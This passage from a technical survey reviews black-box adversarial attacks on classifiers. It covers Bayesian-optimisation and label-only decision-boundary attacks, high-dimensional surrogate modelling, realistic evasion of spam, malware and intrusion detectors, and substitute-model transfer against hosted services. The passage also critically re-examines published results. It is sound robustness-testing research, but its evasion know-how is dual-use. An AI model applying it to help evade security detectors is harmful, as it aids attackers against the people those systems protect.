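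Those attacks followed gradients, but a function that is flat in one place and steep in another is also hard to model with a Gaussian process that has a single variance, as the Goldstein–Price example showed. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) fitted its Gaussian process to the log-probability difference.

Neither version helps much if the scores themselves move in steps, as they do in a classifier built from decision trees.

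### When fewer scores come back

If the service returns its top two scores, the tester can still compute the untargeted margin. If it returns only one, the tester can try to lower that score and watch for a new label. A targeted attack is harder because the tester can't see the target class's score until that class ranks high enough to be returned.

Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a picture of the target class. Their attack alternates between moving towards the original picture and raising the target's score, and always keeps the target on the list. For label-only access, they replaced the missing score with an estimate. With one visible label, this is essentially the share of copies with slight random noise that the classifier assigns to the target class. If 30 of 50 copies get that label, the estimate is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.07, and requires 50 queries.

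They tested all three kinds of access on an image classifier with randomly chosen target classes:

| Answer received | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

At one commercial service's quoted price of $2.40 per thousand queries, the median label-only attack would cost about $6,500 per picture, compared with $28 for an attack that uses all the scores. Later methods need far fewer queries, but the gap remains. In their 2023 review, Suya and colleagues reported that, with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used all the scores almost always succeeded.

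### The shortest distance to the decision boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a better objective for label-only access. They search for a direction instead of a picture. For a direction θ, the objective is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the classifier mislabels x + λθ/‖θ‖.

The objective g is the distance from the original input to the decision boundary, where the label changes, along a given direction. The direction with the smallest g gives the smallest change that fools the classifier. A score-based attack usually fixes the perturbation limit and lowers the margin, whereas this attack requires a wrong label and reduces the size of the change. It succeeds once g falls below the limit.

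Suppose there are two input variables and the boundary is a straight line 3 units from the original input. The distance g to the boundary is 3.00 straight towards the line, 3.46 at 30 degrees from that direction and 6.00 at 60 degrees. A small change in direction changes g only slightly, even though each query returns only a label. Cheng and colleagues showed that g can be continuous for decision trees too. In the straight-line example, a path at 90 degrees or more never reaches the boundary. Zhang and Yu assign a maximum distance to such directions, so the objective is still flat there.

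Each value of g takes several queries. At 30 degrees, a tester who moves outwards in steps of 1 gets the right label at 1, 2 and 3 and a wrong one at 4. Halving the interval between 3 and 4 seven times takes seven more queries and locates the boundary to within 0.01. The total is 11 queries, so a budget of 200 covers only 18 directions. Large steps can also jump over a narrow zone of errors and miss the nearest boundary.

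Cheng and colleagues estimated slopes by comparing g in two almost identical directions, which requires precise values of g. Zhang and Yu fitted a Gaussian process to g instead, and argued that this method needs only a rough value for each direction. Locating the boundary to within 0.1 would take 8 queries instead of 11, and the model could treat the remaining error as noise.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) saves more queries by checking only whether a new direction is better or worse than the current one. One query at the current distance along the new direction is enough, because a wrong label there means the boundary is at least as close. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still describes the shortest distance as the objective in this line of work.

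### Which inputs count

For images, the limits are easy to enforce. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the program clips each changed value to within ε of the original and then to the permitted range of 0 to 255, which requires no queries. Pixel values must also be whole numbers, and Carlini and Wagner found that rounding at the end slightly weakens an attack. A tester can avoid this by rounding before each query, so that the objective is always measured on a valid image.

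In other fields, a small norm does not mean that the input still makes sense. A spam filter might reduce an email to a list of word frequencies, and a malware detector might reduce a program to a list of the functions it calls. Searching over these features is convenient, but the result may not match any real email or program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four things to specify for a realistic attack:

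- which changes the attacker can make to the real object, for example only adding to a program and never removing anything
- what the object must still do, which automated tests can check
- whether it looks genuine to a person who inspects it
- whether it survives ordinary processing, such as the removal of unused code

Changing one feature of a real object often changes others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. How much this matters varies. *PAD* (2023) reports from preliminary experiments that side effects hardly weakened attacks in one set of Android features. Pierazzi and colleagues produced working Android apps that evaded a malware detector, taking a few minutes per app on average. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) favours changing the program directly, which avoids translating features back into code. A surrogate then takes a list of edits as input, and the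 search has to handle categories instead of continuous values.

Tabular data, such as loan applications or network logs, have their own rules about which changes are valid. According to *CaFA* (2025), researchers measure the size of a change in many ways, including norms borrowed from work on images, the number of altered features and the importance of each feature. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered which features an attacker can change. Only 13 also considered both the permitted format of each value and the relationships between features.

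Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much the validity of altered records matters when attacking a network intrusion detector. They ran a label-only attack designed for images on 1,000 records, and it changed the detector's answer for 81.8% of them. But it put values as high as 247,739 into fields that must be 0 or 1. Correcting the altered records to follow the format lowered the rate to 42.9%. Discounting unrealistic records cut the original 81.8% to 0.12%.

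The detector was still vulnerable to an attack designed for tabular data, which changed 89.2% of its answers using realistic records. Its worst-case robustness score was 73 out of 100 against the original image attacks but 13 against attacks that respected the data format. Invalid inputs can therefore make a classifier look weaker than it is, and discarding them without trying a suitable attack can make it look much stronger.

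### The 2017 spam study

Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, were among the first to put Bayesian optimisation at the centre of such a test. A spammer who probes a filter has to send an email for each query and may lose an account, so they wanted to use as few queries as possible. Their filters returned a label and a confidence score. With x_A as the original spam email, they minimised

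Pr(the label of x is still "spam"), subject to ‖x − x_A‖₁ ≤ C.

The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, and C is the cost limit. With only two classes, this probability works as well as the margin, because the margin is twice the probability minus 1.

The paper used a dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, dropping two whole-number features and leaving 55 continuous ones. It trained three classifiers on 3,500 emails. The linear one was 91% accurate, and the other two, including a neural network, were 94% accurate. A Gaussian process modelled the probability, and the DIRECT algorithm chose each query by maximising a confidence-bound score. The paper's formula adds the standard error to the prediction, which would suit maximisation, so the plus sign is probably a misprint. DIRECT started from the original email because, with a small C, it might otherwise take very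 long to find a permitted point.

On the neural network with C = 10, Bayesian optimisation needed 16 queries on average, while random search needed over 400. They stopped Bayesian optimisation after 50 queries and random search after 500, but counted each failed Bayesian run as 500 queries. An average of 16 therefore means that at most 3% of those runs failed. If every random try had the same chance of success, an average of 400 would mean that about 63% of the random searches reached their cap, and without the cap the average would be around 1,080. The caps therefore probably understate the advantage of Bayesian optimisation at C = 10. The averages are harder to interpret where failures are common, since an average of 250 could mean that half the Bayesian runs failed. They also did not report how many emails they started from.

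The random-search baseline is a bigger problem. It spread a total change of about 10 over 55 features, or 0.18 per feature, in random directions. If a few words largely determine the filter's output, most of that change is wasted. Against a linear filter, the most effective change under an ℓ₁ limit goes entirely into the most influential feature, as far as its range allows. Trying each feature in both directions takes at most 110 queries and no surrogate model. DIRECT also moves along one feature at a time from its starting point, so some of the advantage over random search may have come from the candidates it generated. Sixteen results are very few for learning how 55 features affect the output, since the usual rule is to collect 550 points before the search starts.

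The altered emails may also be impossible to write. Most of the features in this dataset are word frequencies, given as percentages. In an email of 200 words, a frequency can only be a multiple of 0.5%, so no such email has a frequency of 3.27%. Adding 50 harmless words to it also lowers the frequency of a word that appears four times from 2% to 1.6%, even if the search did not include that change. The experiment sent lists of features straight to the classifier, which a real spammer cannot do.

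Later researchers worked on the text itself. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes earlier methods for turning altered features back into emails, such as inserting special words. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports on an attack that alters the spelling of words. The attack succeeded on 97% of the emails against a simple linear classifier, using an average of 78 queries and changing 22% of the words. With text preprocessing added, the classifier correctly labelled 94% of the emails on which the attack had succeeded. The 2017 study did not test its emails against any such preprocessing.

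Suya and colleagues called their 2017 results preliminary. They were still investigating whether the method would work on images, which have far more inputs.

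## Searching thousands of input dimensions

A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. A 299 by 299 pixel photograph from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, consists of 268,203. Researchers long believed that Gaussian processes were practical for only about 20 variables, so applying Bayesian optimisation to image classifiers required a way to shrink the problem or simplify the model.

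### Distances and length scales

If every variable runs from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random points averages d/6, so the typical distance is about √(d/6). With the p = 2 kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the correlation at that distance is exp(−d/3).

| Variables | Typical distance | Correlation with length scale 0.5 | Length scale that gives a correlation of 0.135 |
|---|---|---|---|
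| 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 0.0003 | 1.0 |
| 3,072 | 22.6 | 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ | 11.3 |
| 268,203 | 211 | 10⁻³⁸⁸²⁶ | 106 |

When the correlations are practically zero, the model predicts the mean with the full standard error everywhere except right next to an evaluated point, and more data hardly help. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) calculated in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* that with 18 variables, the points stay almost independent of one another until there are about 3,000 of them. With 24 variables, they were still almost independent at 5,000 points.

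Many researchers thought that expected improvement would then send queries to the edges of the region, where uncertainty is greatest. Hvarfner and colleagues proved that it stays near the best point instead. If the evaluated points are uncorrelated and the next query is correlated with at most one of them, its correlation ρ with the best point satisfies

ρ √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ (μ − f_min)/σ.

If the best value is two standard deviations below the mean, ρ is at least 0.75. With a length scale of 0.5, the next query is at most 0.38 away from the best point, a very short step when typical distances are over 20. The model's prediction is also the same on all sides of the best point, so it doesn't show which direction leads downhill.

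Longer length scales would restore the correlations, but the data may not determine them. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) showed that the likelihood depends on the length scales only through the weighted squared distances between pairs of evaluated points. Ten points form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 variables, some change to the length scales always leaves the likelihood exactly the same but generally changes the predictions elsewhere. It takes 79 points to have at least as many pairs as a CIFAR-10 image has numbers, and 733 for the ImageNet image. Even then, the data may barely constrain some combinations of length scales.

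*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* investigates a further, numerical problem. Fitting software usually starts from a default length scale, such as 0.69, and adjusts it by following the slope of the likelihood. If all correlations are practically zero at the default, a slightly longer length scale leaves them there, so the slope vanishes and the length scale doesn't change. This happened in a test with 1,000 variables and ten points.

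The acquisition function becomes flat for the same reason, even when it is the logarithm of expected improvement. Its optimiser then returns the random inputs it started from, so the procedure becomes random search. A common remedy is to start some of the optimiser's runs from copies of the best inputs with about 20 variables changed, which makes the search more local.

### Fewer variables or a smaller region

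For images, the simplest remedy is to search for a low-resolution perturbation. The search chooses, say, a 14 by 14 grid of values for each of the three colours, or 588 numbers, then enlarges the grids to the size of the image and adds them to the pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each value across a block of pixels, so the largest change stays the same and the perturbation still meets its ℓ∞ limit. Searching at low resolution works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects on the classifier's output, but it cannot find adversarial examples that need finer detail.

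A random subspace is a more general version of this idea. The search chooses a short list of numbers z and evaluates the input x = Az, where A is a fixed random matrix. This works well if the function depends on only a few directions. The subspace can also be learned, for example by an autoencoder (a neural network trained to compress and restore images), but that requires suitable training images.

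Additive models keep all the variables and divide them into groups A₁ to A_M:

f(x) = f₁(x_A₁) + … + f_M(x_A_M).

The kernel is then a sum with one term per group of variables. The function values at two inputs that match in one group remain correlated even if the inputs are far apart in all the others, and the user can maximise the acquisition function one group at a time. The model is wrong if variables in different groups interact.

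A trust region can also limit a Gaussian-process search. TuRBO, a widely used method from 2019, searches within a box around the best point found so far. The model can still fit poorly inside the box, because typical distances in a box with side L and d variables grow with L√d. Tang and Paulson (2026), in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, found that with a length scale of 0.5 and 40 or more variables, points were still nearly independent under the model in boxes with sides of 0.4 and 0.8. In boxes with sides of 0.1 and 0.2, the model could be too smooth to follow local detail. They made the length-scale prior proportional to L√d, and the resulting method beat TuRBO on three test functions of 50 and 100 variables and on a route-planning problem with 60. Scaling by √d alone gave about the same results as ordinary TuRBO.

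A sparsity prior assumes that most variables have no effect unless the data show otherwise. SAASBO, which uses such a prior, did best on average in Hvarfner and colleagues' tests on functions with only a few important variables. It is slow because it averages over many plausible sets of length scales instead of choosing one. Sparsity is probably a poor assumption for attacks under an ℓ∞ limit, because these typically make small changes to many pixels.

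### Why do longer length scales work?

Hvarfner and colleagues argued that all these remedies work by making the model simpler, which increases the correlation between points, and that lengthening the length scales does this directly. They multiplied the usual prior on each length scale by √d. The most likely length scale under this prior is the one in the last column of the table above, and the correlation at a typical distance stays at 0.135 however many variables there are. The data can still move each length scale away from this value. They also fixed σ² at 1, because it tends to shrink during the search when it is fitted. They tested ordinary Bayesian optimisation with these changes on five practical problems with 124 to 6,392 variables, and it beat all the specialised methods on three.

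Researchers disagree about the reason. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* attributes much of the improvement to avoiding vanishing slopes. Its method puts no prior on the length scales, starts the fit at √d/10, and starts some of the acquisition searches near the best points. It did better than the √d prior on two of four problems and slightly worse on the other two. The paper attributes success on problems with around 1,000 variables to local search rather than to a well-fitted model. It also warns that two popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favours long length scales.

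Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, used an even simpler surrogate, a linear model. An ordinary linear model fails because its acquisition function is always highest on the boundary, so the search ends up in the corners. They avoided this by first mapping the inputs onto a sphere. With 1,000 evaluations, the linear model matched the best methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 variables, even though 1,000 results cannot determine 6,392 slopes. It was generally less accurate than a Gaussian process at predicting the values of random inputs, but about as accurate on the inputs evaluated next in the search. They suggested that this is because those inputs lie close together, and most functions are nearly linear over a small region, but they consider the question open.

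Tang and colleagues replaced the separate length scales with one shared by all variables and changed nothing else. They tested this on random functions of 100 variables, each with its own length scale, which should have favoured separate ones. The optimiser still found lower values with the shared length scale at three levels of variation. Separate length scales did better only under extreme variation, when the functions' length scales could differ by a factor of up to 199. On six practical problems, the shared length scale was clearly better on two, and the evidence on the others was weaker or mixed.

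These explanations are largely compatible. When there are no more results than variables, no model can describe the whole region. Knowing roughly which way is downhill near the best point may be enough, and a simple model can learn this from less data. The practical problems in these papers include robot control, route planning and car design. A classifier's scores may be less smooth than the functions in those problems, so it isn't clear how much the new priors would help an attack.

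### The 2020 image study

Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, attacked image classifiers with a Gaussian process several years before these findings. Their attacks are targeted, see the scores of all classes and have an ℓ∞ limit. Restated for minimisation, the objective is

log Σ Fᵢ(x + g(δ)) − log F_t(x + g(δ)), with the sum over all classes i other than t.

Here t is the target class, δ is a low-resolution perturbation, and g enlarges it by bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring values. The objective is a log-probability difference that uses the sum of the other classes' scores instead of the highest. It falls below zero when the target class has more than half the probability, but the attack stops as soon as the classifier returns the target label. The surrogate has a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, and the acquisition function is a confidence bound with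 b = 2.

The best resolution varied between images in their first tests, so they chose it by the same likelihood they used to fit the kernel. Every 40 queries, the program does the following:

1. It converts all the perturbations tried so far to each candidate resolution.
2. It fits a separate Gaussian process to each set of converted perturbations.
3. It continues at the resolution whose fitted model gives the observed values the highest likelihood.

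This takes computing time but no queries. Another version uses an additive model at a fixed resolution. On CIFAR-10, it divides 588 variables into 12 groups of 49. Every 40 queries, it tries 20 random divisions and keeps the one with the highest likelihood.

They tested the attacks on 50 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They targeted all nine wrong labels for each image, making 450 attacks per dataset, and allowed up to 1,000 queries per attack. They also attacked 50 ImageNet images, with one random target and up to 2,000 queries each. For comparison, they ran the evolutionary algorithm GenAttack and two methods that estimate slopes, AutoZOOM and the older ZOO. The table gives the success rates, followed by the median number of queries in successful attacks.

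| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 82% (42) | 72% (141) | 16% (1,113) |
| Gaussian process with fitted resolution | 98% (75) | 87% (159) | 32% (922) |
| Additive Gaussian process | 97% (46) | 87% (154) | 60% (1,247) |
| GenAttack | 92% (146) | 68% (246) | 12% (1,354) |
| AutoZOOM | 99% (229) | 38% (102) | 2% (1,451) |
| ZOO | 1% (128) | 4% (256) | 0% |

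Median query counts are misleading when success rates differ, because a method that succeeds only on the easiest images can have a low median. AutoZOOM needed a median of 102 queries on CIFAR-10 but failed in 62% of the attacks. It was also at a disadvantage because it searches for changes that are small in the ℓ₂ norm, while the test limited their size in the ℓ∞ norm.

The plain Gaussian process was hardly better than GenAttack, the evolutionary algorithm. On ImageNet it fooled the classifier on 8 images and GenAttack did so on 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate test on 27 CIFAR-10 images with an 8 by 8 grid, GenAttack had the higher success rate, 67% to 52%. The additive model succeeded on 30 ImageNet images, a far higher rate than the other methods (95% confidence interval roughly 46% to 72%). It searched 6,912 variables in 27 groups of 256, so even a single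 group was far larger than the supposed limit of 20.

Ru and colleagues also measured how many queries the other methods needed to match the additive model's success rates. The additive model reached 60% on ImageNet with a limit of 1,985 queries, while GenAttack needed 4,711 and AutoZOOM 19,451.

### Attacks that see only labels

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* applied Bayesian optimisation to classifiers that return only a label, where every query before the first success gives the same value. For ℓ∞ limits, the method searches over a grid of at most 18 by 18 values per colour and enlarges it by nearest-neighbour interpolation. For ℓ₂ limits, it builds the perturbation from low-frequency sine and cosine waves, which gives smooth patterns and preserves the ℓ₂ norm. It starts with five random perturbations and then uses expected improvement to choose the rest.

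The main tests started with 1,000 images per dataset, excluded those the classifier already misclassified, and allowed 1,000 queries per image. The comparison method was Sign-OPT, which minimises the distance to the decision boundary. The table shows success rates under ℓ∞ limits and the average number of queries in successful attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.05 is about 13 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

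| Classifier | Limit | Bayesian optimisation | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.05 | 67.5% (46) | 10.3% (660) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 44.3% (72) | 7.5% (706) |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.05 | 78.5% (34) | 15.9% (667) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 70.4% (76) | 31.9% (679) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.1 | 48.9% (149) | 3.5% (938) |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 90.4% (28) | 7.0% (682) |
| MNIST, targeted | 0.3 | 26.2% (130) | 2.4% (976) |

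If the failed attacks count as 1,000 queries each, the average on ResNet50 rises from 46 to about 356 for Bayesian optimisation and from 660 to about 965 for Sign-OPT. The advantage of Bayesian optimisation falls from about fourteenfold to less than threefold, which is still large. Sign-OPT also often runs out of queries before it has reduced its change to the input to the allowed size. According to the paper, existing attacks can approach the same success rates with 50,000 to 100,000 queries.

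Much of the advantage comes from the choice of perturbations rather than from the surrogate. On ResNet50 with an ℓ₂ limit of 20, Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 66.7% of images when it combined low-frequency waves and 33.3% when it combined random patterns. Sign-OPT improved from 43.5% to 56.0% when it searched low-frequency patterns too, which closed about half its gap with Bayesian optimisation. On VGG16, Sign-OPT improved from 60.6% to 70.8%, close to the 72.0% for Bayesian optimisation, but still needed far more queries.

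The low query counts also suggest that the surrogate contributed little. A successful attack on ResNet50 took 46 queries on average. Five of these were random, and the surrogate could only spread out the rest. Random perturbations from the same grid might have done nearly as well, but the paper did not test this.

### Gradient estimates and random search

ZOO estimates the slope for each variable from two queries:

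∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / (2h),

where eᵢ is a step along variable i alone and h is a small number. To save queries, ZOO updates only a few variables at a time and concentrates on those that seem important, but Ru and colleagues report that it still needs millions of queries for one adversarial example.

Evolution strategies change all variables at once. They draw n random directions u₁, …, uₙ from a standard normal distribution and estimate the whole slope as

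(1/(nh)) Σⱼ f(x + huⱼ) uⱼ.

Directions with high objective values get more weight, so the average tends to point towards higher values, and the attacker steps the opposite way. The attacker can use far fewer directions than there are variables, but the estimate is then noisy. Ilyas and colleagues used this method for the attacks that took a median of 11,550 queries.

Random search doesn't use gradients either. SimBA picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds or subtracts a small step, and keeps the change if it helps. Square Attack changes the colour of randomly placed squares of various sizes. It was published in 2020, too late for Ru and colleagues' comparison, and is still the usual benchmark for score-based attacks.

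*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaced the squares with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full ℓ∞ limit. In each iteration, it reverses this change in one colour channel of one superpixel, and keeps the reversal if the margin does not get worse. It starts with the whole image and moves on to smaller superpixels. On 19 ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 iterations, its success rate averaged 2.1 percentage points higher than that of the best of four other attacks, including Square Attack. On an ordinary ResNet-50, it reached 87.3%, compared with 84.6% for Square Attack. These rates include any images that the classifier would have misclassified without an attack, so they overstate every method's effect.

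*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduced RIBA, a more recent attack that again fits a regression model, but a much simpler one than a Gaussian process. A neural network with six hidden units predicts the log-probability difference for a given perturbation. A second component generates random perturbations and learns to make ones that the network rates highly. Between queries, both train on all previous results. The network provides no standard error, so exploration comes from the randomness of the generated perturbations.

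The table compares the attacks on classifiers that return all scores, with a budget of 10,000 queries. It gives the average and median number of queries in successful untargeted attacks.

| Classifier | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 233 / 116 | 147 / 67 | 107 / 50 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 1,567 / 1,021 | 221 / 31 | 239 / 66 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1,154 / 690 | 204 / 102 | 311 / 79 |

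RIBA and Square Attack each succeeded on at least 99% of the images in every case, while SimBA succeeded on 80% to 85% of the ImageNet images. RIBA's advantage was clearest on CIFAR-10, but Krone and colleagues had tuned its settings on that classifier and used the recommended settings for the other attacks. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed fewer queries on average for both classifiers, but RIBA had the lower median on ViT-B/16, a transformer. Krone and colleagues think this is because Square Attack's starting pattern suits convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, RIBA needed an average of 2,069 queries and Square Attack needed 2,779.

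### When extra queries are cheaper than a model

Random search needs almost no computing time between queries. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs much more computing time than most alternatives, and recommend it when querying the target takes far more resources than running the attack. Their program refits the Gaussian process every five queries by computing the likelihood for 5,000 combinations of parameters. Each likelihood requires a matrix factorisation, which takes about n³/3 operations after n queries. Over 1,985 queries, that adds up to about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 3.6 hours on a processor that performs 100 billion per second.

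GenAttack needed up to 4,711 queries for the same success rate on ImageNet. At 20 milliseconds per query, these take 94 seconds. The Gaussian process would be faster only if the 2,726 extra queries took nearly five seconds each. Better hardware, less frequent refitting or a surrogate that needs less computation would lower this threshold. The computing time of Doumont and colleagues' linear model grows only in proportion to the number of results, and they used it on molecule-design problems with 20,000 evaluations.

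People who test a classifier on their own computers can therefore usually start with random search. A method that needs fewer queries may be better if they have to pay for queries or can only make a limited number. At $2.40 per thousand, saving 2,726 queries saves $6.54 per photograph, which may be more than the price of 3.6 hours of processor time. If a service allows 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 1,985 takes two days, while one that needs 4,711 takes five.

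## Training a substitute classifier from the target's answers

With any of the attacks described so far, a tester with a thousand photographs must run a thousand separate searches. A substitute model can reduce this work because the tester trains it once and can then use it for every photograph. According to Suya and colleagues, how well adversarial examples made with the substitute transfer to the target depends on how similar the two models are, at least near the relevant decision boundaries, and on whether the attack finds weaknesses that other models share.

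### Choosing inputs for the target to label

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, trained substitutes using only the target's labels. They did not want to assume that an attacker owns tens of thousands of labelled images, so they generated most of the training inputs themselves:

1. Collect a few realistic inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and query the target for their labels.
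2. Choose an architecture that suits the task and train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
3. From each input x with label y, make a new input x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x)), where F_y is the substitute's score for class y.
4. Query the target for the new labels, add the results to the training set, and return to step 2.

Papernot and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for pixel values from 0 to 1, so step 3 moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the label. They reasoned that the substitute needs more data in directions where its output changes quickly. They also tried random noise as inputs, but the substitutes could not learn from it, probably because noise does not resemble the images the target is meant to classify.

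Step 3 uses the current model to determine the next queries, as an acquisition function does, but it produces one new input from every existing input without comparing candidates. The attacker retrains the substitute only after labelling the whole batch. The substitute has to be roughly right along the boundaries between all the classes, whereas an acquisition function can ignore regions where the objective is almost certainly high. The rule in step 3 has no standard error to show where the substitute is already reliable, so some of the queries are probably wasted.

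A positive λ also tends to move inputs away from the boundary, because it makes the substitute more confident in the existing label. When Papernot and colleagues periodically reversed the sign, the substitute agreed with a neural-network target on 89% of test images after nine rounds, compared with 78% without the reversals. They suggested that the reversals helped because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the permitted range, but the steps towards the boundary may also have been more informative.

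The training set doubles every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues extended only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round after the third, which reduced the total to 2,000 queries after six rounds and 3,600 after ten.

### The attacks on hosted classifiers

Papernot and colleagues attacked only models trained through their own accounts. They uploaded MNIST digits to MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and each service automatically trained a classifier on them. The researchers disclosed the attacks to all three companies.

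They made an adversarial example from each of the 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the substitute's error. The table shows how many of these examples the target misclassified at ε = 0.3, or about 77 on a 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Target | Substitute | Queries for training | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network, started from 150 test images | 9,600 | 84.24% |
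| MetaMind | Neural network, started from 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.83% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | Logistic regression, with both refinements | 2,000 | 97.72% |

The only query count the paper gives for MetaMind is 6,400, which fits the hand-drawn digits; 9,600 comes from doubling 150 images six times. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which probably explains why such a simple substitute worked so well.

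The attack used 800 training queries for 10,000 examples, or less than a tenth of a query per image, far fewer than any attack in the previous section. But the changes were nearly ten times the limit of 8 that is common for photographs. Digits remain readable after changes this large, and the attack depended on their size. Against a target that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, the examples succeeded 22% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5. The rates in the table also include images that the targets would have misclassified anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two. Papernot and colleagues did not compare the results with random changes of the same size, which might also have caused some of the errors.

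### A rough copy and a faithful one

The substitute behind the 84.24% result was not a good digit classifier. It was 81% accurate, compared with 95% for its target, and the one trained from hand-drawn digits was only 67% accurate. A linear target shows why a rough copy can be enough. Suppose the target's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights wᵢ. The attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction suggested by the substitute. If the substitute has the right sign for a share q of the total weight, the target's score changes by

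ε · (2q − 1) · Σ|wᵢ|.

This formula doesn't include the sizes of the substitute's weights. If all the signs are right, the attack is as strong as a white-box attack, even if the two models disagree on many ordinary images. If 60% are right, the attack has a fifth of the effect, so the attacker needs a change five times as large. If 50% are right, the effects cancel out. Papernot and colleagues found that the slopes of their substitute and target neural networks had the same sign more often than chance would predict, especially for pixels in the middle of the image, and that the agreement grew during training.

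They concluded that a substitute's accuracy is not strongly correlated with how often its adversarial examples also fool the target, because a traffic-sign substitute with 60% accuracy did at least as well as two with 71%. However, the correlation is 0.88 among the nine digit substitutes for which they list both numbers. Differences in architecture may explain much of this correlation. The three substitutes without convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, had some of the lowest accuracies, and their adversarial examples fooled the target 43% to 54% of the time, compared with 61% to 76% for the others.

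Copying a model faithfully takes many more queries than training a substitute. Papernot and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small neural network. They trained substitutes with over 100,000 parameters using 2,000 queries. Someone who wants to steal a model, or predict its answer to a particular input, needs the more faithful copy.

A substitute can copy the target's behaviour perfectly and still have different internals. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) considered two networks that compute the same function but represent the input differently. Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks' outputs, so adversarial examples transfer perfectly, but a change to the internal representation usually doesn't transfer. If the representations have 512 dimensions and one is a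 random rotation of the other, the effect on the second network is on average only 3.5% as large as on the first, and half the time it is in the opposite direction.

### When examples transfer

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to label face images as real or manipulated, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They made adversarial examples on each classifier with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 and tested them on the other 59. They could separate the causes of transfer by comparing pairs that differed in only one respect.

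The factor that raised the success rate most depended on the attack. With AutoAttack, a combination of standard attacks, it was sharing the exact architecture, which added 22 percentage points. The second attack looked for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts and added noise. Shared pretraining raised its success rate by 21 points and shared training data by 19, more than any other factor.

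Transfer between an average pair of detectors was poor, with success rates of 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for the second attack. But when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if an example from any eligible detector worked, the rate rose to 64%, even after they excluded detectors that shared the target's architecture or were trained on all of its training data. That left 30 or 40 substitutes and two attacks, so a real attacker might have to send the target 60 to 80 examples per image to find one that works. The 64% rate therefore applies to an attacker who has many substitutes and can query the target. Someone with one arbitrary substitute and a single AutoAttack try would face the 7% rate, so a tester who fails this way has learned little about the target's robustness.

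Attackers can also optimise one example against several substitutes at once, which Suya and colleagues describe as the simplest way to improve transfer. Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from using up to seven substitutes on CIFAR-10. Their substitutes had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed, so the extra ones may have added too little variety.

### Adversarially trained models

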